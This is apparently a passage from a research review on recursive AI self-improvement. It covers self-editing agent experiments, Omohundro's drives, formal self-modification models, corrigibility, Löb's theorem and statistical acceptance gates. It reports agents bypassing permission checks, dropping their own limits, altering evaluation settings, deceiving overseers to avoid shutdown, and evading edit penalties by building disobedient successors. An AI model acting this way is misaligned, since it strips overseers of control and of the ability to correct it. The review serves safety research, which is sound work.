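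The starting version completed 42 of 99 episodes on kinds of task the system never practised. Five improvement runs produced versions that completed 18 to 42 more. A comparison system that kept every new set of lessons ended with 24, but its lower score can't be attributed entirely to the missing approval step because it also lacked several other components.

Yang and Xu then let the system rewrite the method by which it improved itself. They decided beforehand to claim safe recursive improvement only if the new method did better on two unseen sets of tasks and its versions had no more unsafe episodes than the old method's. The new method's versions completed 63 more of 297 episodes on one set and 76 more on the other, though with only three runs per method, the advantage could be chance. The new method's versions also touched the table twice, while the old method's never did, so Yang and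 Xu did not make the claim. Two contacts are too few to show that the new method is more dangerous, especially since the old method's robots attempted fewer grasps. But because Yang and Xu had set the condition in advance, they could not explain the contacts away afterward.

The contacts also exposed a weakness in the gate. Seven occurred across all the unseen tasks, all from improved versions and all involving the same part of the gripper, which sits 12 mm below the point that the robot's tools report. The robot could not measure that gap, and the gate admitted only measured facts, so the system could not learn how much clearance it needed. Yang and Xu conclude that the motion-control software, which the system cannot edit, should enforce the clearance.

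### Keeping old versions to return to

Unlike the other restrictions, keeping an archive of old versions can speed up improvement. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, so that each new agent had to build on the latest working one, the best SWE-bench score was 23% instead of 50%. Always building on the highest scorer gave 39.7%. Two of the best agent's ancestors did worse than their parents, so a rule of keeping only improvements would have discarded them. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* similarly reports that an agent's score is an unreliable guide to its potential for further self-improvement, and judges agents by how well their descendants do.

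A developer can keep a varied archive of versions, including poor ones, to experiment with in a sandbox, and still be strict about which versions run outside the sandbox. Going back to an old version has limits. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that restoring a robot's software does not repair an object it has broken. Similarly, restoring a coding agent does not recover customer data it has deleted. An old version that passed its tests may also fail under new conditions.

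### Why safety failures persist after detection

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, describe how a single failure can become a lasting one. Suppose two coding agents find a way to bypass a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record, while the other saves it as a skill, earns a high score with it and uses it again. A model later trained on the second agent's work may learn the same shortcut. Selection favors the shortcut because the score rewards finished tasks regardless of permissions, and inheritance passes it on.

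Their taxonomy lists six forms of such risks: shifting priorities, accumulating errors, contaminated experience, weakening safety properties, distorted evaluation, and the spread of unsafe tendencies to successors. It also lists five places where the risks arise or persist: the agent's stored files, the model's weights, the evaluation process, the computers and software it runs on, and the procedure for making updates. Freezing the weights directly addresses only one of these five. It is less clear how common these problems are. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether repeated selection for usefulness erodes safety when nobody is attacking the system.

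Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, tested the mechanism directly in October. Their original program checks whether a user has permission every time the user requests an action. A language model then edits the program to run more efficiently, for instance by reusing an earlier answer, and the edited version passes all the tests. Later the service adds a new way to withdraw permission, so a reused answer can be wrong. New tests reveal the problem, but the controlling software's response determines whether the unsafe program keeps running.

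Relying on old test scores can keep unsafe programs in use. In 48 histories, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as editors and selection software partly from the Darwin Gödel Machine, ranking programs by their old scores did this in 22 cases, even though a correct program was available in the archive every time. After the scores were refreshed and editing continued for the same number of edits, no unsafe program remained in use according to the original tests, though 3 of the 48 failed on new combinations of events. In another 72 histories, rechecking only the program used as the basis for the next edit left 22 unsafe programs running, while rechecking the program about to run left none.

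Designers also have to decide what to run when every candidate fails. A common rule is to keep the current program, which is dangerous if that program has itself failed. Starting from 42 failed programs, GPT-5.6 Sol met this situation 6 times and Sonnet 8 times. Returning to the original program restored safety in all 14 cases, while keeping the current one restored it in none. However, the original is not always safe. When a separate rule change made every stored program invalid, the only safe option was to pause until the editor produced one that passed.

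Overall, repairs also worked better when they started from the original program rather than the failed one. Three other models tried to repair the same 42 failures over six generations. When they edited the failed program, 14 were still unsafe at the end, compared with 1 when they edited the original. The difference varied by model, and one of the three repaired all of its programs either way.

These precautions did not reduce improvement much. In 288 matched comparisons, fully testing every change, or returning to an old version that passed the current tests, produced fully correct programs that on average needed over 43% fewer resources to run than the originals. That figure leaves out the resources used for testing, which can exceed the savings if a program is rarely used. The study also assumes a correct original program and correct tests, and a developer of a more general system may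 have neither.

### Which restrictions have held

In these experiments, restrictions enforced by separate software worked much better than restrictions written into text the system could edit. GPT-4 dropped limits from its own code in 2023, and a Darwin Gödel Machine variant ignored a direct instruction in 2025. Locked scoring programs, fixed approval rules and retested fallbacks worked with models up to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, although gaps in the tests still let some failures through. For Opus 5.5, the only evidence is a single proposed change, which the kernel rejected because of its cost.

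All of these systems worked on narrow tasks with automatic scoring, and none of the experiments asked a capable model to defeat the restrictions. According to OpenAI, five of its agents ran commands on the company's research computers and changed evaluation settings during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. A write restriction is therefore only as reliable as the security of the computers that enforce it, and the published self-editing experiments have barely tested that security against the strongest models.

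## Whether an agent would choose to change itself

How long a write restriction lasts depends partly on whether the system works against it, which depends on whether changing itself would serve its goals. Theorists usually study this using idealized agents that always take the option with the highest score. Here, words like "prefers" mean that one option scores higher than another in the agent's calculation, and imply nothing about feelings.

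### Omohundro's argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known case that such agents would change themselves. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, or "drives", unless something explicitly counteracts them.

One drive pushes an agent to improve its methods. A faster algorithm takes effort to find and install only once, then helps with everything the system does afterward, so the sooner the system makes the change, the more it gains. This holds for almost any goal. A change of goals also affects everything the agent does afterward, but for the worse, judged by its current goals. Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. If someone altered it to value checkers too, it would play less chess, so the present robot, which values only winning at chess, resists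 the change. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) calls the utility function the "most precious part of a system". This function is the rule that gives each outcome a number for the agent to maximize.

A single edit can improve an AI system's methods but also disturb its goals. Omohundro therefore expects these systems to study their own design closely before changing it, and to state their goals explicitly so that later versions can check changes against them.

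Omohundro predicts that if a developer locks the code, a contest of measures and countermeasures will follow, because a system will try to get around a lock that blocks its goal. It might alter the software that runs it, or trick an operator into making the change. Omohundro thinks building in an aversion to self-editing would also fail. The talk that presented the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), gives the examples of a system that builds proxies to do the improved computation, and one that adds an interpreter on top of its unchanged code and reprograms the interpreter. The talk calls keeping such systems from improving themselves "a hopeless task" and recommends working on their goals.

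That conclusion depends on quantities the argument does not specify. A system has reason to attack a lock only if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, including the loss from getting caught, and it succeeds only if it is more capable than whoever maintains the lock. An ordinary lock may be enough for a weak system with a modest goal.

Omohundro also lists exceptions to goal protection. An agent short of storage might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict might give itself a desire to retaliate even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and show this desire to its opponent as a deterrent. Bargaining is the exception of most practical interest. A system that expects to be destroyed otherwise may accept new goals that keep part of the old ones. So a credible threat of shutdown can sometimes make an agent accept correction, though it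 also gives the agent a reason to remove the threat.

### What the argument assumes about rationality

Omohundro assumes that advanced systems will come to maximize expected utility. For each action, they multiply the value they assign to each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, then choose the action with the highest total. This assumption is based on a theorem from economics. Omohundro says that agents that behave in any other way risk losing resources for nothing. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in a circle. In markets and natural selection, agents suffer only for the weaknesses that rivals currently exploit, but a system that can inspect its own design could look for all its weaknesses and remove those that take few resources to fix.

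Knowing that a system acts as if it maximizes a utility function doesn't tell us whether it will protect its code. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that, without self-modification, every possible way of behaving maximizes some utility function. For any behavior, we can define a function that gives 1 when the latest action fits it and 0 when it doesn't. Even a thermostat maximizes a utility function in this sense. Drives such as code protection follow only if the system's goal concerns how the world turns out later and its planning covers the effects of changing itself.

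*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) disputes the claim about planning. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of moves its designers gave it to search, so more computing power would never lead it to consider resisting an engineer. This is true of a conventional chess engine, but the argument is much less reassuring about a coding agent, which can run almost any command on a computer, including one that edits its own settings.

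Designers can also be wrong about which actions an agent can take. Everitt and colleagues imagine a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. The designers think its only options are chess moves, but a bug lets the interface accept a command that resets the agent's utility function to a constant 1. Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it evaluates its own future.

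### Formal models of the choice

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring did the earlier formal work in 2011, dropping the usual assumption that an agent sits outside the world it acts on. In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, the agent can rewrite its own code and the environment can read it, so an agent can in effect die by turning itself into something that no longer pursues its goal. The companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau), also lets the environment rewrite the code, and gives the agent a "delusion box" that replaces its observations with whatever it specifies.

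Suppose an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It assigns probability P to the box existing, and expects an average reward of r if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box gives it more than P on average, because a working box delivers the full reward of 1. Not using it gives less than P × r + (1 − P). The agent therefore starts using the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds if r is 0.5. After that, its reward can't rise, and the only thing it can lose is the code that operates the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that, under reasonable conditions, it behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to survive. Their argument covers a simple special case, and they present most of their results as "statements" rather than theorems. Of the four agents with ordinary aims that they compared, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids relying on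 the box, because it would learn nothing about the world from signals it wrote itself.

Everitt and colleagues set false observations aside and study what happens when an agent can replace its own policy (the rule that picks its next action from its history) or its utility function. Each action in their model has two parts, something the agent does in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. A plan's value is the expected sum

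s₁ + γs₂ + γ²s₃ + …

where each s is a score from 0 to 1 and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. To compute this, the agent needs a utility function to score the later steps and a prediction of how it will act in them. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of filling in those blanks.

| Agent | Scores the future with | Predicts its future actions from | If it can change itself |
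|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either policy; the result is the same | Replaces its utility function |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Is indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will actually have | Makes only harmless changes |

If a chess agent with the hedonistic value function installs a utility function that always returns 1, its total discounted utility is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. No plan can score higher, so the agent types the command that makes this change. Afterward it has no incentive to play well, and in the worst case its only incentive is to stay in operation.

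An ignorant agent predicts its future behavior as if its current policy will continue no matter how it modifies itself. It therefore gives the same score to every self-modification that accompanies the same outward action, and may choose any of them, including one that wrecks it. Designers produce such agents when they model actions as affecting only the outside world. One of the paper's examples of self-modification is a Mars rover that damages its own computer by running into a rock.

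For the realistic agent, the proof goes step by step:

1. Suppose the agent's starting policy is the best one by its starting utility function.
2. It considers switching to a policy that would act worse after some possible observation.
3. It gives every possible observation a probability above zero, and its modifications don't affect what it will observe. The switch therefore lowers its expected score.
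4. So it never makes that switch, and whatever policy it does adopt is also the best one in the situations the agent actually reaches.
5. The same reasoning then applies to the next step, and to every step after it.

Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy never modifies itself, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. A safety case needs this stronger result, because a developer can't choose which of several equally good policies the agent will settle on.

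The theorem assumes the agent can make any change to itself at any time, which makes the result stronger. Its other assumptions are harder to meet. The agent must know what each modification will do. The world's response must not depend on what the agent has done to itself, which excludes Omohundro's retaliation case, where the opponent reacts to the new utility function. The theorem also doesn't cover altering the evidence. A realistic chess agent would leave its utility function alone but might rig the program that reports who won.

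Most importantly for self-improvement, the theorem's agent starts with an optimal policy, so it has no better planner to find. The theorem therefore can't show how an agent with limited computing power should weigh a real improvement against the risk of a mistake. The only part that carries over to such an agent is the principle that it should judge the result of a change by its present goals.

### A worked example and a penalty

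Suppose an agent expects to produce 80 units of its goal if it stays as it is and 100 with a better planner. It could also install a new utility function that would give a score of 1,000 while the agent produced only 5 units. The three agents score these options as follows.

| Option | Units produced | Hedonistic score | Ignorant score | Realistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
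| Better planner | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| New utility function | 5 | 1,000 | 80 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function. It scores the planner at 100 only if it foresees the planner's effect, but its choice is the same either way. The ignorant agent rates three options equally, so it may end up with 100, 80 or 5 units. The realistic agent installs the planner, improving its methods while keeping its goal, as Omohundro predicted.

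Now suppose the developer wants no self-editing and subtracts 30 from the agent's score whenever it edits its own files. The realistic agent scores the planner at 100 − 30 = 70, below 80, and declines. If the ignorant agent recognizes the action as an edit, it also declines, since either edit now scores 50. The penalty does not affect the hedonistic agent, because it scores the future with the new utility function, which need not include the penalty.

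The realistic agent can also leave its own files alone, write a separate program that contains the better planner, and hand over the work. If building the program takes 5 units off the score, the agent gets 95. It gains whenever the reduction is less than 20, and raising the penalty from 30 to 1,000 makes no difference because the penalty never applies. Even the ignorant agent may do this, because it mispredicts only itself and the separate program is part of the outside world. Extending the penalty to new programs raises the drafting problem of defining which ones count as successors, which is harder for a coding agent because writing programs is its ordinary work.

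A penalty also blocks edits that the developer would welcome, such as one that makes the same behavior run faster. Everitt and colleagues expect that an exemption for only those edits would be hard to write. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) raises a more basic objection to penalties for deceiving or manipulating people. The agent still gains from misleading its programmers, so it has a reason to look for ways to do so that the definition of deception misses. The paper compares this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The objection applies equally to the penalty on edits, which leaves the 20-unit gain in place and covers only one way of getting it.

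### Corrigibility and utility indifference

The realistic agent protects its starting utility function even if that function is a mistake. If the programmers notice the error and try to fix it, the agent resists because it judges the fix by the faulty function. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a realistic agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns would prefer to change itself so that it stops learning.

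Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with correction. It must at least tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures or report that they are broken. It must preserve these behaviors when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

Making an agent uncertain about its goals isn't enough to make it accept correction. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is told to maximize people's internal satisfaction and must learn what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

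A small version of the problem is an agent with a shutdown button. The simplest design gives the agent its task score if nobody presses the button and a fixed score for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 80, shutdown is worth 10, and the programmers will press the button with probability one-half. The agent's expected score is then 45. If deceiving the programmers lowers its task score by 5 but cuts that probability to one-tenth, its expected score rises to 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 10 = 68.5, so it deceives them. If the shutdown score is 200 instead, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

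Utility indifference tries to remove both incentives by adjusting the shutdown score so that the agent expects the same total either way. The idea comes from Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, and Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, adapts it to agents that might manipulate how people choose their values. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze, the agent receives this correction when somebody presses the button:

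correction = (expected task score if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown score if somebody presses)

In the example, the correction is 80 − 10 = 70, which brings the shutdown case up to 80. Deceiving the programmers would now lower the total to 75 in both cases, so the agent has no reason to do it. Once somebody presses the button, the agent shuts down, because the correction is already fixed and its actions can affect only the shutdown score.

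The method fails on self-modification. Suppose the agent is writing a successor, and making the successor obey the button would lower the task score by 1. With an obedient successor, the agent expects a score of 79 whether or not anyone presses the button. With a disobedient one, the task score stays at 80. Even if the shutdown score falls to −1,000, the correction rises to 1,080, so the total is still 80. The agent therefore builds the disobedient successor. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so however little obedience lowered the task score and however bad the failed shutdown. The same holds when the agent rewrites its own source code. They report that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it held false beliefs, which can lead it into bad gambles.

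The agent also has an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score from just watching the coin is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The expected score if the button isn't pressed is then 10, and the correction raises the score if it is pressed to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, as though pressing the button could prevent bad luck. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit to doing damage after bad luck so that people press it.

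Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that no known design met all their requirements. Some researchers think this made corrigibility look harder than it is, and they have since worked out indifference methods in full, with proofs of correctness. Another proposal lets an agent change its utility function to maximize satisfaction across its present and future functions. This makes the agent open to correction, but it also restores some of the incentive to adopt a function that reports 1,000. The proposal therefore needs a further penalty for changes that merely make satisfaction easier.

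Other work ranks safety strictly above the task, so that no gain in task score could justify creating a disobedient successor. This answers the 1-unit example. But Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent told to preserve shutdown above all else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Such rankings also guarantee little once an attacker has altered the agent. Whether an arbitrary altered agent is still safe is undecidable, for reasons close to Rice's theorem, although it remains possible to check its behavior over a limited number of steps.

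### Trained language models

A language model has no file that holds its utility function. Developers write an objective function, the rule that scores the model's output during training, but the trained model does not necessarily pursue it. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that earned reward for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When researchers put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. It had apparently learned to value keys for their own sake.

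This weakens the link between the theorems and real systems. Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, can create an incentive for hedonistic self-modification. But their result concerns an agent that calculates and maximizes its future reward, and training on rewards doesn't necessarily produce one. A developer also can't confirm that a language model is realistic in their sense, because that would require finding its goals among billions of weights and checking that it uses them to judge its own future. The ignorant agent's mistake is probably the most applicable to real systems. For example, a coding agent that edits a settings file to finish a task may fail to work out how the edit will affect its later behavior.

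Salib uses the same uncertainty to argue against Omohundro. If a system can't locate its own goals, it can't copy them reliably into an improved version, and training that version on the same objective function may produce different goals. A capable system would then have the same reason to fear its successor that people have to fear a misaligned AI. In the worked example, suppose the improved version has probability p of pursuing something else and yielding only 5 units. Its expected value is then 100 − 95p units, so the agent should decline the improvement if p is above about 21%.

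Whether AI systems develop this caution in time depends on the order in which their abilities emerge. Salib expects them to recognize the risk first, then become able to improve themselves, and solve alignment last. Progress would then pause at around human level, at least if the choice were theirs. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, had earlier used an economic model to find conditions under which a self-improving AI would restrain itself. Salib notes that the model assumes the AI can't solve alignment and can improve only by building narrower systems specialized in gaining power.

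Competition could remove the restraint. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Self-improvement races* argues that each AI in a race has an incentive to take risks to win, especially if its rivals' goals differ greatly from its own. If the agent in the example expected only 40 units from not changing itself, because a rival would take the rest, it should accept the improvement at any p below about 63%. Salib replies that AI systems may find it easier than people do to cooperate. *Self-improvement races* also allows for that possibility, but neither side has tested it on systems capable of such a race.

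Salib's argument is also weaker for the self-improvement that is common now. An agent that edits only its scaffold keeps its weights, so it has less reason to expect its goals to change. However, the self-modified agents in SEABench had more safety failures than their unchanged copies. A system's reluctance to change itself also would not stop its developers from training a successor.

A system may also change itself in harmful ways without wanting to. GPT-4, for instance, dropped the limits on model calls from the code it was rewriting, and it did not have to value its own improvement to do so. In a loop like this, making the model indifferent to self-modification would not be enough, because the rule for accepting changes can still favor such edits.

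## Testing a proposed change before accepting it

A system's acceptance gate is the rule that determines which changes the system keeps. A gate can require a mathematical proof that a change is an improvement, or it can accept statistical evidence from tests. A proof gives the stronger guarantee, but self-editing agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine use benchmarks because useful proofs are hard to find.

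### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the best-known design for testing changes by proof. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves.

The initial code contains a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the cost of each instruction, whatever the designers know about the environment, the utility function, and the initial code itself. (Including the code's own description is not circular, since a program can print its own text.) The machine then works as follows:

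1. The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. It gives each one running time in proportion to a probability that the designers assigned to it, and raises the limits in each new phase.
2. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording an observed fact about the machine's memory. They therefore can't write an invalid proof.
3. A program can also write a candidate rewrite, called a switchprog.
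4. The searcher looks for a proof of the target theorem, which compares two choices at a stated time t₁: *expected utility of running the switchprog > expected utility of leaving the code as it is*.
5. If it finds a proof before t₁, the machine runs the switchprog, which may replace anything in the software, including the proof searcher.

Leaving the code as it is means continuing to search, so the right-hand side includes the value of every rewrite the searcher might find later. A proof of the target theorem therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. Schmidhuber calls a rewrite with such a proof globally optimal.

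This optimality is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial search method. The new code need not be the best possible program, and a machine that never finds a proof keeps its original code. The result also requires consistent axioms, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that a ruinous rewrite is best. Consistent axioms can still misdescribe the environment, in which case the machine can validly prove that a harmful change is an improvement.

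### Why useful proofs are hard to find

Some target theorems should be easy to prove. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. The proof only has to show that installing the rewrite has higher utility than not installing it, without calculating either utility, and a lasting gain in speed clearly outweighs the brief time installation takes.

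Other improvements have no proof. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must pass over some real improvements. It must also pass over any whose proofs are too long for its time and memory. Schmidhuber thinks these limits should not worry us, because people can't do much either when no proof exists. But engineers often adopt changes without proof, after testing them.

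Suppose a coding agent proposes adding the sentence "run the tests before submitting" to its instructions. To prove that this helps, the agent would need axioms about the code that customers will send, the bugs in that code, and how the language model will respond to the new sentence in each case. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) identifies this requirement as the practical difficulty. The Gödel machine can reason about uncertainty, but someone must supply a formal model of a complex learning system and its surroundings. A better theorem prover would find proofs faster but would still need that model. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends Schmidhuber's optimality guarantee to a self-improving program built around a language model, but it also takes the axioms and the utility function as given.

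### Löb's theorem

Proof-based gates have a further problem when the proposed change is a successor that also relies on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", which approve successors like themselves. An agent usually can't check each of its successor's future decisions, especially if the successor reasons better than it does, so it has to approve the successor's way of making decisions. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this kind of reasoning about future versions Vingean reflection.

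If the successor acts only on what it can prove, the agent needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem limits when the agent can know this. Let T be a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and φ any statement. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. In other words, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can prove that its own proof of a statement would be correct only when it can already prove the statement.

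The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Assume that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ".
2. If T proves ψ, it also proves the equivalent sentence "if T proves ψ, then φ". T can check its own proof of ψ, so it proves "T proves ψ" as well, and φ follows. T can carry out this whole argument, so it proves "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ".
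3. Together with the assumption, this gives T a proof of "if T proves ψ, then φ".
4. That sentence is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and T can confirm that it does.
5. From steps 3 and 4, T proves φ.

When φ is the false statement 0 = 1, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "T is consistent". A consistent T therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

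*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows how this blocks self-modification. Its agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof in T that the suggested action is at least as good as the fallback.

Now suppose the suggestion is to install a successor of the same design that also reasons in T. The successor will either take its own fallback action, which the agent already knows to be acceptable, or do something that T proves is at least as good. To approve the successor, the agent must therefore prove, for every action, "if T proves that this action is at least as good as the fallback, then it is". But by Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback.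 T doesn't prove this in any sensible case, so the agent can't approve the successor, even if it is an exact copy of the agent.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Gödel machine has the same problem. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the machine's theory is consistent, but the machine can't prove this. If the theory were inconsistent, the unmodified machine might happen to "prove" its way to an ideal plan. Since the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

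### Partial remedies and what they give up

Adding an axiom that T's proofs are always true makes T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with what they call the procrastination paradox, in which an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have proof that the button will be pressed later, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

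Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's simplest remedy is a chain of theories. T₀ is standard set theory, and each later theory adds the assumption that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, which can approve one that reasons in T₅. After seven rewrites the chain reaches T₀ and stops. This remedy doesn't allow indefinite self-improvement, and each successor has weaker axioms than the version that approved it.

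Fallenstein later found a sequence of theories that never runs out, in which each theory proves that the next one up is reliable. The proof covers only statements of the form "for every number n, this condition holds", where a computer can check the condition for each n, such as "up to time n, the AI does not destroy the world". It doesn't cover "somebody will eventually press the button", because no amount of waiting could show that claim to be false. The sequence therefore suits safety limits better than goals the system must eventually achieve. Fallenstein and Soares extend it to some of these goals by making later rewards count for less, which requires the agent to care when things happen.

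Another remedy from the 2013 paper, parametric polymorphism, replaces the fixed number of remaining steps with an unspecified number. A LessWrong discussion, *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, is about whether a chain of successors must still end. One reply explains that these agents never learn the number and can always approve another successor. It also notes that the agents in this line of work have so far aimed for a good enough result or an improvement on a fallback, rather than the best policy.

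*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) restricts how a machine can rewrite itself. If the modified part can only think and the unmodified part decides whether to act, the original version has much less to verify. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once sentences can refer to themselves, and proposes two that remain consistent.

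A developer can avoid much of the problem by keeping the gate outside the system. A gate that reasons in T₁ can approve any number of successors that reason in T₀, because it never has to prove that T₁ itself is sound. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about tiling agents, similarly favors research that keeps one level of the system fixed, but accepts that unrestricted self-improvement requires overcoming the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle is therefore most serious for a system that must approve changes to its own gate. Giving up formal proof doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system designed to avoid the obstacle had the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

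### What a test score can establish

A statistical gate runs the current version and the candidate on a set of test cases and compares their average scores. Chance affects both averages. If the n test cases are independent random draws from the tasks that matter and each score is between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the probability that a system's measured average differs from its true average by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

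For 95% confidence, set that probability to 0.05 and solve for ε. With 10,000 cases,

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136,

so the score is accurate to about 1.4 percentage points. If a developer tests 1,000 candidates, some will be lucky. To be 95% confident that all 1,000 scores are accurate at once, the developer allows each one a thousandth of the error probability:

ε = √(ln(2 × 1,000/0.05) / 20,000) ≈ 0.0230.

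The margin rises only to 2.3 points because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. Two scores can be off in opposite directions, so a measured lead proves an improvement only if it exceeds twice the margin, or 4.6 points here.

This calculation requires the developer to fix all 1,000 candidates before seeing any results, but a self-improving system designs each candidate in response to how earlier ones did. Suppose the test consists of 10,000 true-or-false questions, and 1,000 candidates all guess at random. About half score slightly above 50% and the rest slightly below. The next candidate reverses the answers of those that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 1,000. It will score about 60% on this test and 50% on new questions, because the vote combines the small chance deviations in the earlier candidates' scores.

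A developer can respond by limiting which candidates the system can ever produce, limiting what it learns from the test, or using new test cases each time.

### Limiting the candidates: the two-gate rule

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, take the first approach. They consider the reachable family, which is every predictor (a rule that maps inputs to answers) that the system could come to use under its own policy for changing itself. They measure the family's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the family contains a matching predictor for each possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For instance, rules that divide a line into yes and no regions with at most d boundaries have capacity d + 1.

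Wang and colleagues' main theorem concerns a guarantee from learning theory that, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough to find a predictor close to the best in the family, however the examples are distributed. They prove that the guarantee still holds under self-modification if and only if the capacity of the reachable family is bounded. When it is bounded, a large enough sample gives an accurate score for every member at once. Without a bound, there are arbitrarily large sets of examples that the family can label in every possible way, so the examples a learner has seen may give it no information about the rest.

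The capacity bound has to apply to the whole family of predictors the system can reach. A system that holds one predictor at a time has zero capacity at every moment, but if it can replace that predictor with any other, the family has unlimited capacity. Wang and colleagues also show how a series of apparently sensible edits can lead to unlimited capacity. If each edit adds capacity without worsening the fit to the available data, and the system's utility function rewards capacity, the system keeps accepting such edits forever.

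Their two-gate rule accepts a change only if it passes both of these checks:

- **Validation margin:** on test data kept separate from training, the new version's measured error is lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ.
- **Capacity cap:** every predictor available to the new version belongs to a family that the developer fixed before looking at the test data, and that family's capacity is at most K. The developer sets K according to the amount of training data.

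With high probability, the measured error of every predictor in the capped family is within ε of its true error. Comparing the old and new versions can therefore overstate the improvement by at most 2ε, and subtracting this from the required measured improvement leaves a real improvement of at least τ. Because ε already covers every predictor the system could propose, the same test data can be reused any number of times. The number of accepted changes is also limited, since each one lowers the true error by at least τ. If the starting error is 30%, the lowest error in the family is 10% and τ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 changes.

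The rule works well for a small family. The coding agent that could switch among 50 approved configurations has a margin of 1.9 points with 10,000 test cases, however many times it reuses them. But if the agent may write any 1,000-character patch to its scaffold, with 256 possible values per character, the same formula gives a margin of 53 points, which is too wide to be useful. The rule is even less practical for changes to weights. Even ignoring constants, a margin of 5 points takes about 400 test cases per unit of capacity, and a network with a billion weights typically has a capacity in the billions.

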